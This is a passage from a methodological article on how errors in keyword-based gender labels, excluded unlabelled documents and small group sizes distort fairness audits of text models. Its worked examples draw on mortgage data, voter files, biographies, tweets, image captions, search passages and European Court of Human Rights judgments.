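Chen and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented town that has a rich neighbourhood, with 70 people from group *a* and 30 from group *b*, and a poor one with the numbers reversed. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%. The gap grows from 40 points to 100 because the assigned group and the bank's decision both depend only on neighbourhood. A word like "wife" can exaggerate a gap in the same way if it indicates the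 subject of a case better than the applicant's gender.

Labelling errors can make a real difference look larger as well as smaller. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception that errors can only make a difference look smaller. This is true for a regression with one explanatory variable and errors unrelated to the outcome. With several variables, even unrelated errors can exaggerate an effect, and errors related to the outcome can bias the estimate in any direction. They studied trained text classifiers but say that their argument extends to dictionary-based classification, which includes keyword rules. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, 85% reported figures such as precision (another name for PPV) or recall (sensitivity), and one corrected for the errors.

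Xin and colleagues measured both effects in data linking 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. Using the voters' self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. When the researchers instead inferred race from names and addresses, the gap was $3.42. Putting some voters in the wrong group would on its own have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the method's errors varied by neighbourhood, as premiums do, and this widened the gap by more than the mixing narrowed it. After adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

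The kind of documents a rule misses can matter more than the number it misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) estimates the difference in pay between remote and other jobs from 35,618 LinkedIn postings, using a language model's labels for remote work. The estimate based on these labels was nearly 40% too low. Few of the jobs labelled remote were false positives, and removing them did not change the estimate, while removing the missed cases eliminated the error. Choosing the same number of missed cases at random removed two thirds of the error.

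Labelling errors related to the outcome are probably common in audits that use keyword rules on court judgments. Family words are concentrated in certain kinds of case, long documents produce more false matches, and the predictions of a model that uses the text are likely to depend on both subject and length. The simple multiplier is therefore best treated as describing favourable conditions.

### Leaving out documents without a label

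Auditors often drop the unidentified group and compare only the documents that received a label. This can create a gap even if every label is correct. Suppose the model again predicts a violation in 50% of both women's and men's judgments, and a cautious pattern-in-context rule correctly labels 120 of the 200 women's judgments and 600 of the 800 men's. If the rule identifies women mainly in judgments that describe their family life, and the model predicts a violation in 72 of the 120 labelled women's judgments, the women's rate is 60%. If the labelled men's judgments are a fair sample, the men's rate is still 50%, and the audit reports a 10-point gap.

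Pipal and colleagues separate this effect from mislabelling. Because they knew every voter's self-reported race, they could calculate a gap with the inferred labels, with the true labels for the same voters, and with the true labels for everyone. The difference between the first two results is the error from mislabelling, the difference between the last two is the error from selection, and these errors add up exactly to the total error.

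White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Claude Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years, of which 4.4 came from dropping voters the model labelled "Unknown". The Black voters with that label had an average age of 55, against 50 for all Black voters, so dropping them lowered the average age of those who remained. Correcting for how often the model confuses one race with another would not remove this error, because it comes from which voters are dropped within each race.

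The researchers then filled in the missing labels using another program, which almost eliminated the error in the age gap. But this increased the error in the gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration. The true gap was 53 points, which Haiku's labels alone understated by 19 points and the combined labels by 26. Any-match rules with a single list involve a similar trade-off, since they leave nothing unlabelled but count the women they miss as men.

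The unlabelled documents are seldom a random sample. *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?* (2026) inferred the gender of 465,707 scientists from their first names and left a quarter of them as "unknown". The unknown share varied systematically by country, field and generation. Stricter thresholds for accepting a label left more scientists unlabelled, but women stayed at about 21% of those with a label. That stability is mildly reassuring, but it can't establish the share of women among the unlabelled scientists.

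Being stricter about labels can also make the error worse. Chen and colleagues examined about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicant's reported race, and compared this with race guessed from the applicant's neighbourhood. When they raised the probability required to assign a label from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants left unclassified rose from 6.5% to 63%. The guessed labels exaggerated the gap in approval rates between White and Black applicants, and the exaggeration tended to grow as the threshold rose. The Black applicants who were still classified lived mostly in heavily Black neighbourhoods, where approval rates for Black applicants were lower than elsewhere.

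### Small groups and absolute gaps

Even with perfect labels, a small group produces unreliable rates. El Kacemi and colleagues' word list split their test judgments into groups of 931 and 69. Suppose a model's true rate of positive predictions is 50% in both groups. The standard error of the observed difference, which is its typical size by chance, is

√[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/69 + 1/931)] = 0.062

or 6.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way. With two groups of 500, it would extend about 6 points. The smaller group causes nearly all of this uncertainty, and adding a million judgments to the larger one would only reduce the standard error to 6.0 points.

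*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reverses this calculation, finding how extreme the predictions for a group of a given size must be before an auditor can rule out chance. In the example, the rate among the 69 would have to be below about 38% or above about 62%. Very small groups may never give a conclusive result, however large the disparity looks. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) adds that metrics jump as a small group changes size. One changed prediction moves the rate by 1.4 percentage points in a group of 69 and by 10 percentage points in a group of 10.

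Reporting the gap as an absolute value introduces a further error. If there is no real difference, the signed gap is as likely to be positive as negative and averages zero over many samples. Its absolute value can't be negative, so the chance differences no longer cancel. When the signed gap follows a normal distribution around zero, the average absolute gap is the standard error times √(2/π), or about 0.8. For groups of 69 and 931:

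expected absolute DPD = 0.062 × 0.80 = 0.050

An even-handed model would therefore show an average demographic parity difference of about 5 points. The difference would exceed 10 points in about one sample in nine.

Equalized odds difference (EOD) is worse in this respect because it uses smaller subsets and then takes the larger of two absolute gaps. Suppose the court found a violation in half of each group, and the model's true-positive rate is 70% and its false-positive rate 30% for everyone. The expected EOD is then about 9 percentage points, even though there is no real gap.

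*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proves that several common summaries of group differences, including the average absolute deviation across groups, are too large on average. The overestimate is larger when some groups are small, as often happens when auditors combine several characteristics. In a widely used dataset of US incomes, many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain a single person. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, does not solve the problem because each new sample adds more chance variation. The resulting intervals are too high and miss the true value too often.

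*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* shows that ordinary variation between runs of a model can look like harm concentrated in one subgroup. After a common fairness adjustment, the subgroup that lost the most accuracy lost a median of 7.6 points more than the population as a whole across many tests. Comparing two runs of the unadjusted model, with different random seeds and different samples of the data, gave 5.6 points on the same measure.

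With two groups, the simplest remedy is to report the signed gap with its confidence interval. The interval accounts only for chance, not labelling error, so a rule applied to a million documents can give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) points out that methods for inferring group membership are often least accurate for the smallest groups, so estimates for these groups may have both wide intervals and large labelling errors.

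### Using probabilities instead of labels

Chen and colleagues also proposed an estimator that weights each person's outcome by their probability of belonging to each group, instead of assigning them to one. If someone has a 60% probability of being a woman, their outcome has a weight of 0.6 in the women's average and 0.4 in the men's. This method includes everyone and doesn't require choosing a threshold.

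The method requires correct probabilities and an outcome that is unrelated to group membership among people with the same proxy information, such as surname and address. If White applicants have higher approval rates than their Black neighbours, the estimator understates the gap, as it did in the mortgage data.

A keyword rule gives no probabilities, but an auditor could estimate them from a hand-coded sample. In the running example, a judgment has a 60% probability of being a woman's if the rule puts it in the female group, and 2.9% otherwise. The second condition requires women's and men's judgments to have the same rate of positive predictions within each observed group. This is false whenever there is a real gap and the rule's errors are unrelated to the outcome. With true rates of 40% and 30%, the weighted gap is 4.3 points, which is further from the true gap of 10 points than the 5.7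 points from simple labels.

Pipal and colleagues found the same pattern in party registration. Simple labels understated the gap between White and Black voters by 36% to 65%, and weighting by probabilities understated it by 58% to 81%. A newer method, BIRDiE, estimated the gap to within 3 points of its true value of 53. It assumes that surnames don't help predict party once race and location are known. Gendered keywords are unlikely to meet a similar assumption, because "wife" still gives information about the subject of a case once the applicant's gender is known.

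Weighting would work better if the probabilities used the whole text. A model's prediction depends only on its input text, so if an auditor knew the true probability that the applicant is female given that entire text, the second condition would hold automatically for demographic parity. A keyword rule discards nearly all of this information by reducing a judgment to a match or a non-match.

Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, proves that turning even good probabilities into labels generally distorts comparisons between groups, some much more than others. In his main simulation, when everyone was assigned to their most probable group, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true value 1% of the time.

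### Bounds on the true gap

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, ask what an auditor can conclude without assuming anything about how the errors relate to the outcome. They imagine two datasets drawn from the same population. Both contain proxy information, but only the first has outcomes and only the second has group labels. The auditor can't match individuals between them.

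They prove that an auditor in this situation generally cannot determine the true gap, even with unlimited data. The exceptions are when the proxy perfectly predicts the group or the outcome, or when the auditor adds a strong assumption such as the one behind the weighted estimator. The same holds for gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The auditor can instead calculate the range of gaps that fit both datasets.

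For the example with true rates of 40% and 30%, the auditor would know the following:

- The observed female group has 300 judgments, of which 108 have a positive prediction and 180 are women's.
- The comparison group has 700 judgments, of which 212 have a positive prediction and 20 are women's.

These figures don't show how many of the positive predictions belong to women. At one extreme, all 108 positive predictions in the female group could be women's, along with 20 in the comparison group. Women would then have 128 positive predictions in 200 judgments (64%), and men the other 192 in 800 (24%). At the other extreme, women could have none and men all 320, giving rates of 0% and 40%. If a positive prediction counts as favourable, the true gap could be anything from 40 points in women's favour to 40 points in men's.

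This range is too wide to show whether the model is fair, but it does show how much of the reported 5.7 points depends on an assumption about the errors. Better proxies give narrower ranges. Kallus and colleagues obtained wide ranges for mortgage lending, where they used location or income as a proxy for race, and narrow ones for doses of the drug warfarin, where they had genetic information.

When an auditor takes keyword error rates from someone else's validation study, no dataset contains both true gender and the audited model's outcomes, as in the two-dataset setting. But the bounds also require a document with a given keyword result to be equally likely to be a woman's in both datasets. PPV and NPV change with the share of women and the type of text, so values from restaurant reviews or another court will usually fail this condition.

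An auditor who hand-codes gender in a random sample of the audited documents has both the true gender and the model's prediction for each document in the sample. The auditor can then check directly whether the labelling errors are related to the outcome, and use the sample to correct the estimate.

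## Keyword labels compared with human labels

Researchers have compared keyword labels with human ones for search results, biographies, tweets and image captions. The share of labels that match ranges from 57% to nearly 100%, but the human labels record different things: the gender of a particular person, the gender a passage mostly discusses, or the gender a stranger assigns to someone in a photograph. An accuracy figure is useful to an auditor only if the audit needs the same kind of label.

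### A word score and 893 search passages

The score that rates the passage about the boy and his mother as neutral comes from a method for auditing search engines. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, gave each gender a list of 158 words, including first names that went to that gender in at least 75% of US births. For a passage with *f* feminine and *m* masculine words, the neutrality score is

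1, if *f* + *m* ≤ 1

1 − |*f*/(*f* + *m*) − 0.5| − |*m*/(*f* + *m*) − 0.5|, otherwise

A passage with six feminine and four masculine words scores 0.8. A passage with two or more gendered words, all of the same gender, scores 0. A passage with only one gendered word scores 1, because Rekabsaz and colleagues wanted to limit the effect of stray matches.

The ranking metric NFaiRR (normalized fairness of retrieval results) is a weighted sum of the neutrality scores of a query's top ten results, divided by the highest sum that any ordering of the candidate passages could reach. The result at rank *i* has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *i*), so a wrong score for the top result affects the metric about 3.5 times as much as a wrong score for the tenth.

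Mousavian and colleagues tested the neutrality score on 893 passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of web text for search research. They chose 40 queries at random from two existing sets and took the top ten passages that each of four search programs returned. Three crowdworkers labelled each passage male, female or neutral, and the majority decided. When all three chose different labels, an expert labelled the passage. In total, 636 passages were labelled neutral, 113 female and 144 male.

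These labels describe what a passage is about, which may not be a single person. The instructions asked whether the text explicitly discusses one gender, so a passage about Elon Musk is labeled male and one that covers women and men equally is labeled neutral. In one example, the instructions label as male a list of six computer scientists that includes Grace Hopper. The instructions also told the crowdworkers to consider whether a passage has more words for one gender than for the other. The crowdworkers were therefore partly doing what the score does, which should have made their labels agree with it more.

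Mousavian and colleagues compared the score with the human labels by counting a passage as neutral if it scored exactly 1 and as gendered otherwise. The score matched the human label for 78.4% of passages, only slightly more than the 71.2% that would match if every passage were labelled neutral.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of easy agreement. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ the share that would match by chance, then

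κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Answering "neutral" every time gives a kappa of 0. The neutrality score's kappa was 0.39. Only one set of whole numbers fits both the accuracy and the kappa:

| | People chose male or female | People chose neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Score marks passage as gendered | 100 | 36 |
| Score marks passage as neutral | 157 | 600 |

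People labeled 71.2% of the passages neutral, and the score was neutral for 84.8%. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be neutral for 60.4% of passages and both gendered for 4.4%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 64.8%. The observed agreement is 78.4%, so kappa is (0.784 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648), or 0.39.

The score's specificity is 94%, but its sensitivity to gendered passages is only 39%, a weakness hidden by its overall accuracy. An auditor who relied on the score would conclude that 15% of the passages are gendered, whereas human labelers marked 29%. The PPV is 74% and the NPV 79%, so if the errors were unrelated to the outcome, a true 10-point difference between gendered and neutral passages would be measured as 5.3 points.

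The human labels aren't perfectly reliable either. Fleiss's kappa, which extends the same idea to more than two labellers, was 0.575 for the crowdworkers. Mousavian and colleagues call this moderate agreement. A majority vote of three labellers is more reliable than one labeller, but some of the score's apparent errors are probably passages that reasonable readers would label differently.

The choice of labels may also affect which search program looks fairest. For one set of 20 queries, a program called TinyBERT ranked first of the four on NFaiRR but third on a new metric that Mousavian and colleagues calculated from the human labels. The metrics' different formulas may explain part of this difference. For the other set of 20 queries, the same program ranked first on both metrics.

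### A test in which gendered words define the right answer

The neutrality score did worse on Grep-BiasIR, an existing dataset, with an accuracy of 57.3% and a kappa of 0.27. Always answering "gendered" would have been more accurate, at about two thirds correct.

This is weaker evidence against keyword rules than it looks, because the labels in *Grep-BiasIR* themselves depend on gendered words. For that dataset, Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) wrote 118 search queries, such as "how to become ceo", and paired each with two short texts. They then made female, male and neutral versions of each text by swapping words, for example "women", "men" and "people". Two researchers reviewed the quality of the texts, but each label only records which version a text is.

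The swaps used eight masculine words, such as "father" and "him", and their eight feminine equivalents. An auditor who searched for those 16 words should therefore get almost every label right. The researchers also removed first names from neutral texts, for example changing "Sara Josephine Baker" to "Baker".

The neutrality score probably fails here because it treats texts with only one gendered word as neutral. Its accuracy and kappa imply that it found only about 36% of the gendered texts and wrongly flagged almost none of the neutral ones. One text about work-life balance in construction has "men's" once in the body and "Men" once in the title. If the score reads only the body, it counts one word and marks the text as neutral. The 57.3% result therefore applies to one word list and one cut-off, and is weak evidence of how well another keyword rule would do.

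### Whether language models do better

Mousavian and colleagues also asked five language models to label the texts, OpenAI's GPT-4o and four smaller models with downloadable weights. They tried prompts with zero, one and three examples on each model, and a further prompt that asked GPT-4o to give its reasoning, for a total of 16 combinations of model and prompt.

They conclude that the models' labels are closer to human labels than the neutrality score is. On Grep-BiasIR, this is true of 15 of the 16 combinations, and the best one, GPT-4o with reasoning, reached a kappa of 0.86. On the new passages, it is true of only four:

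| Labeller | Kappa on the 893 passages |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one example | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one example | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.43 |
| Neutrality score | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three examples | 0.28 |

Results depended heavily on the prompt. Given instructions but no example, GPT-4o agreed less with the human labels than the word lists did. Going from one example to three halved the kappa of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best model on these passages. The researchers picked the best prompt using the same passages on which they report its result, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new ones.

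The paper's abstract reports improvements of 58.77% on Grep-BiasIR and 18.51% on the new passages. These figures are differences in kappa multiplied by 100, not increases in the percentage of passages labelled correctly. On the new passages, kappa rose by 0.1851, from 0.3868 to 0.5719, which is a relative increase of 48%. Accuracy on those passages rose from 78.4% to 81.5%. On Grep-BiasIR, kappa more than tripled.

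Even the accuracies aren't directly comparable, because the models classified passages as male, female or neutral, while the neutrality score only separated gendered passages from neutral ones. If a model labels a passage about women as male, that counts as an error, but the score is counted as correct if it flags the same passage as gendered. Scoring the models on the two-way task could only raise their accuracy or leave it unchanged.

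Models, like word lists, may make more errors on texts about one gender than the other. Among Grep-BiasIR texts that contain stereotypes, Mixtral, one of the smaller models, correctly labelled 76% of the 54 about men and 63% of the 120 about women. GPT-4o correctly labelled 87% and 92%, respectively. With so few texts, these differences could be due to chance.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024. Current models are much more capable and would probably do better, especially at working out whom a pronoun refers to. But a more capable model still can't settle cases where the question is vague, and the crowdworkers often disagreed about whether a passage was "about" one gender. *HALF* used o4-mini to answer a more precise question, the gender of a named applicant in a court case.

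### Biographies

Keyword rules do best on short biographies in the third person. *Bias in Bios* is a widely used dataset for testing whether programs that guess people's occupations make more mistakes for one gender. To build it, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched a large copy of the web for lines that begin with a name followed by a phrase like "is a nurse". They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations and took each person's gender from the pronouns. *Are You Man Enough?* (2021), which reuses the dataset, describes the rule as choosing between "she" and "he" and excluding biographies with neither.

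De-Arteaga and colleagues call these labels "(likely) self-identified", because people usually write their own online biographies or have someone who knows them do it. They add that they can't be sure who wrote any given biography. They report no check of the labels by human readers, but errors are probably few because the biographies are too short to say much about other people. Half have 72 words or fewer, and the longest has 194. The subject's name also usually appears only once or twice, so nearly every later sentence needs a pronoun for the subject.

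The simplest program in the audit recognised 71% of the surgeons labelled male and 54.5% of those labelled female. If the pronouns used for labelling had often referred to a spouse or a colleague, both groups would have mixed women and men, and the difference would be hard to interpret.

Evidence from Wikipedia supports using pronouns to infer gender in biographies. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) reports that a test on 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia biographies found 100% precision (PPV) and 97.6% recall (sensitivity). According to *GeBioToolkit* (2019), the rule assigned each article the gender whose pronouns appeared most often and left 12 articles unlabelled because they had none. The two papers credit the test to different researchers, but their figures match. Although the test found no errors among the 488 labelled articles, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

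*Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (2021) compared the most common pronouns in biographies with the gender recorded in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, and found that the two matched in 98.0% of cases. The sources aren't fully independent, since a volunteer may have taken the gender from the article. Wikidata also wrongly listed a binary gender for some people whose Wikipedia pages identify them as non-binary, so the researchers used Wikipedia's page categories as well.

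A 2% mismatch rate can matter when one group is small. *GeBioToolkit* cites estimates that between 13% and 23% of Wikipedia biographies are about women. If 15% were about women, and every mismatch were a woman labelled as a man, the rule would miss about 13% of the women. That is an extreme case, but an auditor can't rule it out from the overall 98% agreement.

### Self-descriptions on Twitter

Pronouns rarely reveal the gender of someone who writes in the first person. For *Simple Queries as Distant Labels for Predicting Gender on Twitter*, Emmery, Chrupała and Daelemans (2017) instead searched for tweets containing "I'm a" or "I am a" followed by a word such as "woman", "guy" or "girl". They found 19,307 profiles from one week of tweets.

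To check the labels, two people looked at the full profiles of a random sample of users and judged each user's gender. The kappa for their agreement was 0.78, and the researchers kept the 1,456 profiles on which they agreed. The human label is a stranger's impression from a name, photographs and tweets, and users may identify differently. Dropping the disagreements probably also removed the profiles that were hardest to judge.

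The search matched the human label for 80.6% of these users. Many errors came from people repeating someone else's words. Removing tweets marked as retweets left 1,109 profiles, and accuracy rose to 87.3%. These figures imply that the search was right for only about 59% of the 347 profiles removed.

The researchers then removed tweets with quotation marks or colons, which often introduce another speaker. They also reversed the label after phrases such as "I feel like" or "according to". For example, "Don't just assume I'm a guy" now counted as evidence that the writer is a woman. With these changes, accuracy reached 90.0% on the remaining 1,045 profiles, a little over 70% of the original sample. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers wrote the extra rules after studying errors in the same sample.

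Searching for self-descriptions avoids errors from words about relatives, but it introduces an error that pronouns rarely cause in biographies. A phrase can refer to the writer and still be a joke, a quotation or a hypothetical. Even the stricter patterns that Wahle and colleagues used would match "Sometimes I think I'm a girl."

The study only checked profiles that had matched, so it can't show how many women or men the search misses. Most users never write a sentence that the search would match, and those who do may be unusual. This matters less to Emmery and colleagues, who wanted labels for training a program to recognise gender. A program trained on their search results averaged 75.0% accuracy on three test sets, close to the 76.4% for one trained on a hand-labelled collection.

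An audit needs more accurate labels than this. If the labels for both groups had a PPV of 90% and the errors were unrelated to the outcome, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8. With 80.6%, the accuracy before the researchers filtered the tweets, the same gap would appear as about 6.

### Gender from image captions

Researchers who study image-captioning programs have used captions to label the gender of people in photographs. Many use COCO, a set of everyday photographs, each with five captions by different people. They commonly label a photograph male if any caption contains "man" and female if any contains "woman", and discard it if the captions contain both.

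Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, checked this rule against human judgments of the photographs. Three crowdworkers judged the gender of each person who appeared large enough in the photograph, and they could answer "unsure". The photograph's label normally came from the largest person, unless someone of the other gender was more than half as big. As with the Twitter profiles, these labels record perceived gender.

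The caption rule labelled 5,413 photographs. Crowdworkers agreed with the rule on 66.3% of these and contradicted it on 1.4%. For the other 32.3%, the researchers found no single gender label reliable, often because the person was too small or the photograph showed both women and men.

The keyword rule's accuracy is 66% if photographs without a clear gender count as errors, and 98% if the auditor leaves them out. A study that reported only the 98% figure would be accurate about the photographs it covered, but an audit using the rule would still include those without a clear gender.

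The rule also missed most of the photographs it could have labelled. People could assign a single gender to 10,780 photographs, but the rule labelled only 3,591 of them (33%) correctly. It searches for only two words, so it finds no match in a caption about "a girl" or "a lady". Zhao and colleagues tried a list of 16 words, limited the labels to photographs in which the person appeared large enough, and varied how many captions had to mention a gender. These changes increased both the number of correct labels and the accuracy, but the researchers still judged every version inaccurate, incomplete or both.

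Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, got much better results from a similar rule by using only photographs that showed one person. Three people checked 200 photographs labeled female and 200 labeled male, and found that 92% of the female labels and 95% of the male labels were correct. At this sample size, the margins of error are about 4 and 3 points. Most of the errors were in photographs where the person's gender was hard to see.

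The two studies used different word lists and different photographs, so the limit to one person may not explain the whole improvement. But the limit removes an obvious source of error, since a caption that mentions only "a man" may belong to a photograph that also shows a woman. The study doesn't report how many suitable photographs the rule missed.

Captions can also contain guesses. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) describes COCO photographs that don't show a person's gender, where two caption writers described the person as male and two as female. Writers may rely on the setting or on a stereotype. An audit of how people describe those photographs should measure these guesses, but in an audit that uses captions to identify women and men, they can cause labelling errors related to the activity in the picture, and perhaps to the outcome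 of the audit.

### One rule on six kinds of text

Comparing these studies can't fully separate the effect of the text from that of the rule, because each study used its own rule. Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, applied the same majority rule to six datasets that already had gender labels. Their keyword list has pronouns, family words and other gendered nouns, and the rule leaves a text unlabelled if it has equal numbers of male and female keywords. The last two columns of the table below give the PPV of each label.

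| Texts | True share female | Share labelled | Female label correct | Male label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias in Bios* biographies | 46.2% | 95.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Texts that ChatGPT wrote from lists of gendered words | 49.7% | 74.2% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 46.1% | 79.7% | 97.7% | 94.2% |
| Short texts about stereotypes | 49.5% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 94.0% |
| Conversations about people on Wikipedia | 19.7% | 45.1% | 90.4% | 97.0% |
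| Online comments | 59.0% | 77.1% | 96.9% | 81.2% |

The 99.9% for *Bias in Bios* mainly shows that two pronoun searches give the same result, because the dataset's labels come from "she" and "he" and both words are on the keyword list. The ChatGPT texts don't test the keyword labels against human judgment either, because ChatGPT wrote them from words associated with one gender. The other four datasets are more informative.

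In the conversations, the rule labelled fewer than half the texts. Sobhani and Delany suggest that this is because speakers often use names, which the rule can't interpret, instead of pronouns. About 80% of the conversations are about men, so labels assigned at random would be right about 80% of the time for men and 20% for women. Compared with that baseline, the PPV of 90.4% for female labels is a much better result than the 97.0% for male labels.

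The online comments come from a dataset for detecting abusive language. Their human labels record whether a comment refers to women or men, not the writer's gender. The rule does much worse on comments about women, correctly labeling only 63% of them, compared with about 77% of comments about men. Of the comments it labels, 89.0% have the correct label. These figures imply that about half of its labels are female, although 59% of all the comments are about women.

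The cause is probably the word list, which counts "god", "lord", "guys" and "hero" as masculine. People often use these words in online arguments without meaning a particular man, while the feminine equivalents, such as "goddess" and "gals", are much rarer. The same entries cause few errors in biographies, where a dozen pronouns can outnumber a single "hero".

Sobhani and Delany also tried a more elaborate rule that looks for gendered words in certain grammatical positions, such as the subject of a sentence. It labelled more texts in all six datasets, but only 71.9% of its male labels for the online comments were correct. Unlike the pattern-in-context rules described earlier, it doesn't tie the gendered word to a target person. For example, "that guy" can be the subject of a sentence in a comment that is mainly about women.

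### Why the kind of text matters so much

A keyword rule works well when the writer has to refer to the target person by gender and has little reason to mention anyone else. English biographies meet both conditions, mostly because a biographer who doesn't use "she" or "he" after the first sentence must keep repeating the name. In conversation, a speaker can say "I" or use a name, and a search passage about skin care may not concern anyone in particular. Biographies are also short, so they contain fewer matches that refer to other people than court judgments do.

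The share of texts with no correct gender label matters just as much. *Bias in Bios* contains almost none, because every biography has a subject and the rule drops those without "she" or "he". Among the search passages, 71% were neutral, and nearly a third of the photographs that the caption rule labelled had no reliable single gender. A test that includes only texts about one woman or one man can't measure how often a rule assigns a gender where it shouldn't, which an auditor who plans to label a whole archive also needs to know.

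Pronouns indicate gender with high accuracy in biographies, but this is poor evidence for an any-match rule on court judgments, because judgments name officials and relatives alongside the applicant, and some have several applicants. An auditor can use an accuracy figure from another genre to decide which errors to look for, but still has to measure the rule's error rates on judgments.

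## Two keyword rules applied to the same court judgments

Two research groups have used keyword rules to audit models for gender bias on the same 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In *FairLex*, Chalkidis and colleagues searched for gendered words attached to the applicant, while El Kacemi and colleagues searched for them anywhere in the text. Neither group reports checking its gender labels against a hand-coded sample, so the error rates are unknown. The published counts and gaps are still detailed enough to work out which cases each group compared.

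### The judgments and the prediction task

The Court hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a collection of tests for legal language models, uses judgments split by date: 9,000 for training (2001 to 2016), 1,000 for development (2016 to 2017) and 1,000 for testing (2017 to 2019). The model reads the paragraphs that set out the facts of a case and predicts which of ten articles of the Convention the state violated. A case can involve several violations or none. Among the test cases, the Court found 299 violations of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, but only five of Article 9, freedom of religion.

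The task has two versions: in one, the correct answers are the violations the Court found, and in the other, the violations the applicant alleged. El Kacemi and colleagues call their data the "alleged-violations corpus", but the version they used contains the Court's findings. A positive prediction in their audit is therefore a prediction that the applicant wins on that article.

Predictions also depend heavily on what a case is about. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) describes predicting the allegations as similar to topic classification, and notes that predicting violations includes the same step. A model has to recognise that a case concerns property before it can predict a violation of property rights. So two groups of cases can have different rates of positive predictions just because they concern different subjects.

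### Patterns tied to the applicant

Of the 9,000 training cases, Chalkidis and colleagues labelled 4,407 male and 1,287 female and left 3,306 (37%) unidentified, including many with several applicants.

Women make up 23% of the labelled cases. If every existing label were correct and every unidentified case had a single applicant, the true share of women across all cases could be anywhere from 14% to 51%.

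Some of the missing labels may be easy to recover. According to *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), the Court's judgments typically begin with an introduction, followed by a statement of facts. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) reproduces an introduction that gives the applicant's full name with the title "Mr". The prediction task uses only the facts, so the keyword search doesn't cover the introduction. An auditor who also searched the introductions would probably be able to label the gender of many more applicants.

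Chalkidis and colleagues then compared how well a model predicted violations for men and for women. They used macro-F1. For each article, the F1 score combines the model's PPV and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores across articles, so a rare article counts as much as a common one. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 54.4 for men and 60.6 for women, even though it had far fewer women's cases to learn from.

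Chalkidis and colleagues describe this gap as 16.2 points, but their two scores differ by 6.2. A second table supports the smaller figure. It gives the two groups an average of 57.5 and a standard deviation of 3.1, and with two groups the standard deviation is half the gap. The 16.2 is almost certainly a typing error.

The group counts also differ between two tables. One has the 4,407 men and 1,287 women given above, and the other has 4,187 and 1,507. Both pairs add up to 5,694. The second table's percentages, 77% and 23%, match the first table's counts and not the second's, so 4,407 and 1,287 are probably correct.

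The 6.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the patterns identify women in about the same share of test cases as training cases, the women's score is based on roughly 140 cases. The Court found only five violations of Article 9 in the test set, so perhaps one of them is in a woman's case. If exactly one is, the F1 score for that article can go from 0 to 100 depending on whether the model finds it, which moves the women's macro-F1 by nine or ten points. Chalkidis and colleagues averaged five training runs, which reduces noise from training but not from the choice of test cases, and they give no confidence interval.

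They checked whether the country involved explains the gap, because the model performs much better on cases against Central and Eastern European states. The country doesn't seem to explain it. About 83% of men's cases and 81% of women's are against those states, and women's cases score higher both there (61.3 vs. 55.8) and elsewhere (47.1 vs. 35.1). They didn't check whether men and women bring different kinds of complaint, which seems a more likely explanation.

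*HALF* used a language model to fill in many of the missing gender labels for the test cases and found smaller gaps than *FairLex*. Across eight language models, the standard deviation between men's and women's macro-F1 was at most 2.4, which corresponds to a gap of 4.8 points. The two papers used different labels and audited different models, so the comparison can't show which difference made the gaps smaller.

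### Forty words anywhere in the text

El Kacemi and colleagues compared a "protected" group, made up of the 931 test cases that contain any of their 40 keywords, with the other 69 cases. Half of the keywords are feminine and half are masculine, so the protected group includes both women's and men's cases, although they describe the comparison as an audit of applicant gender.

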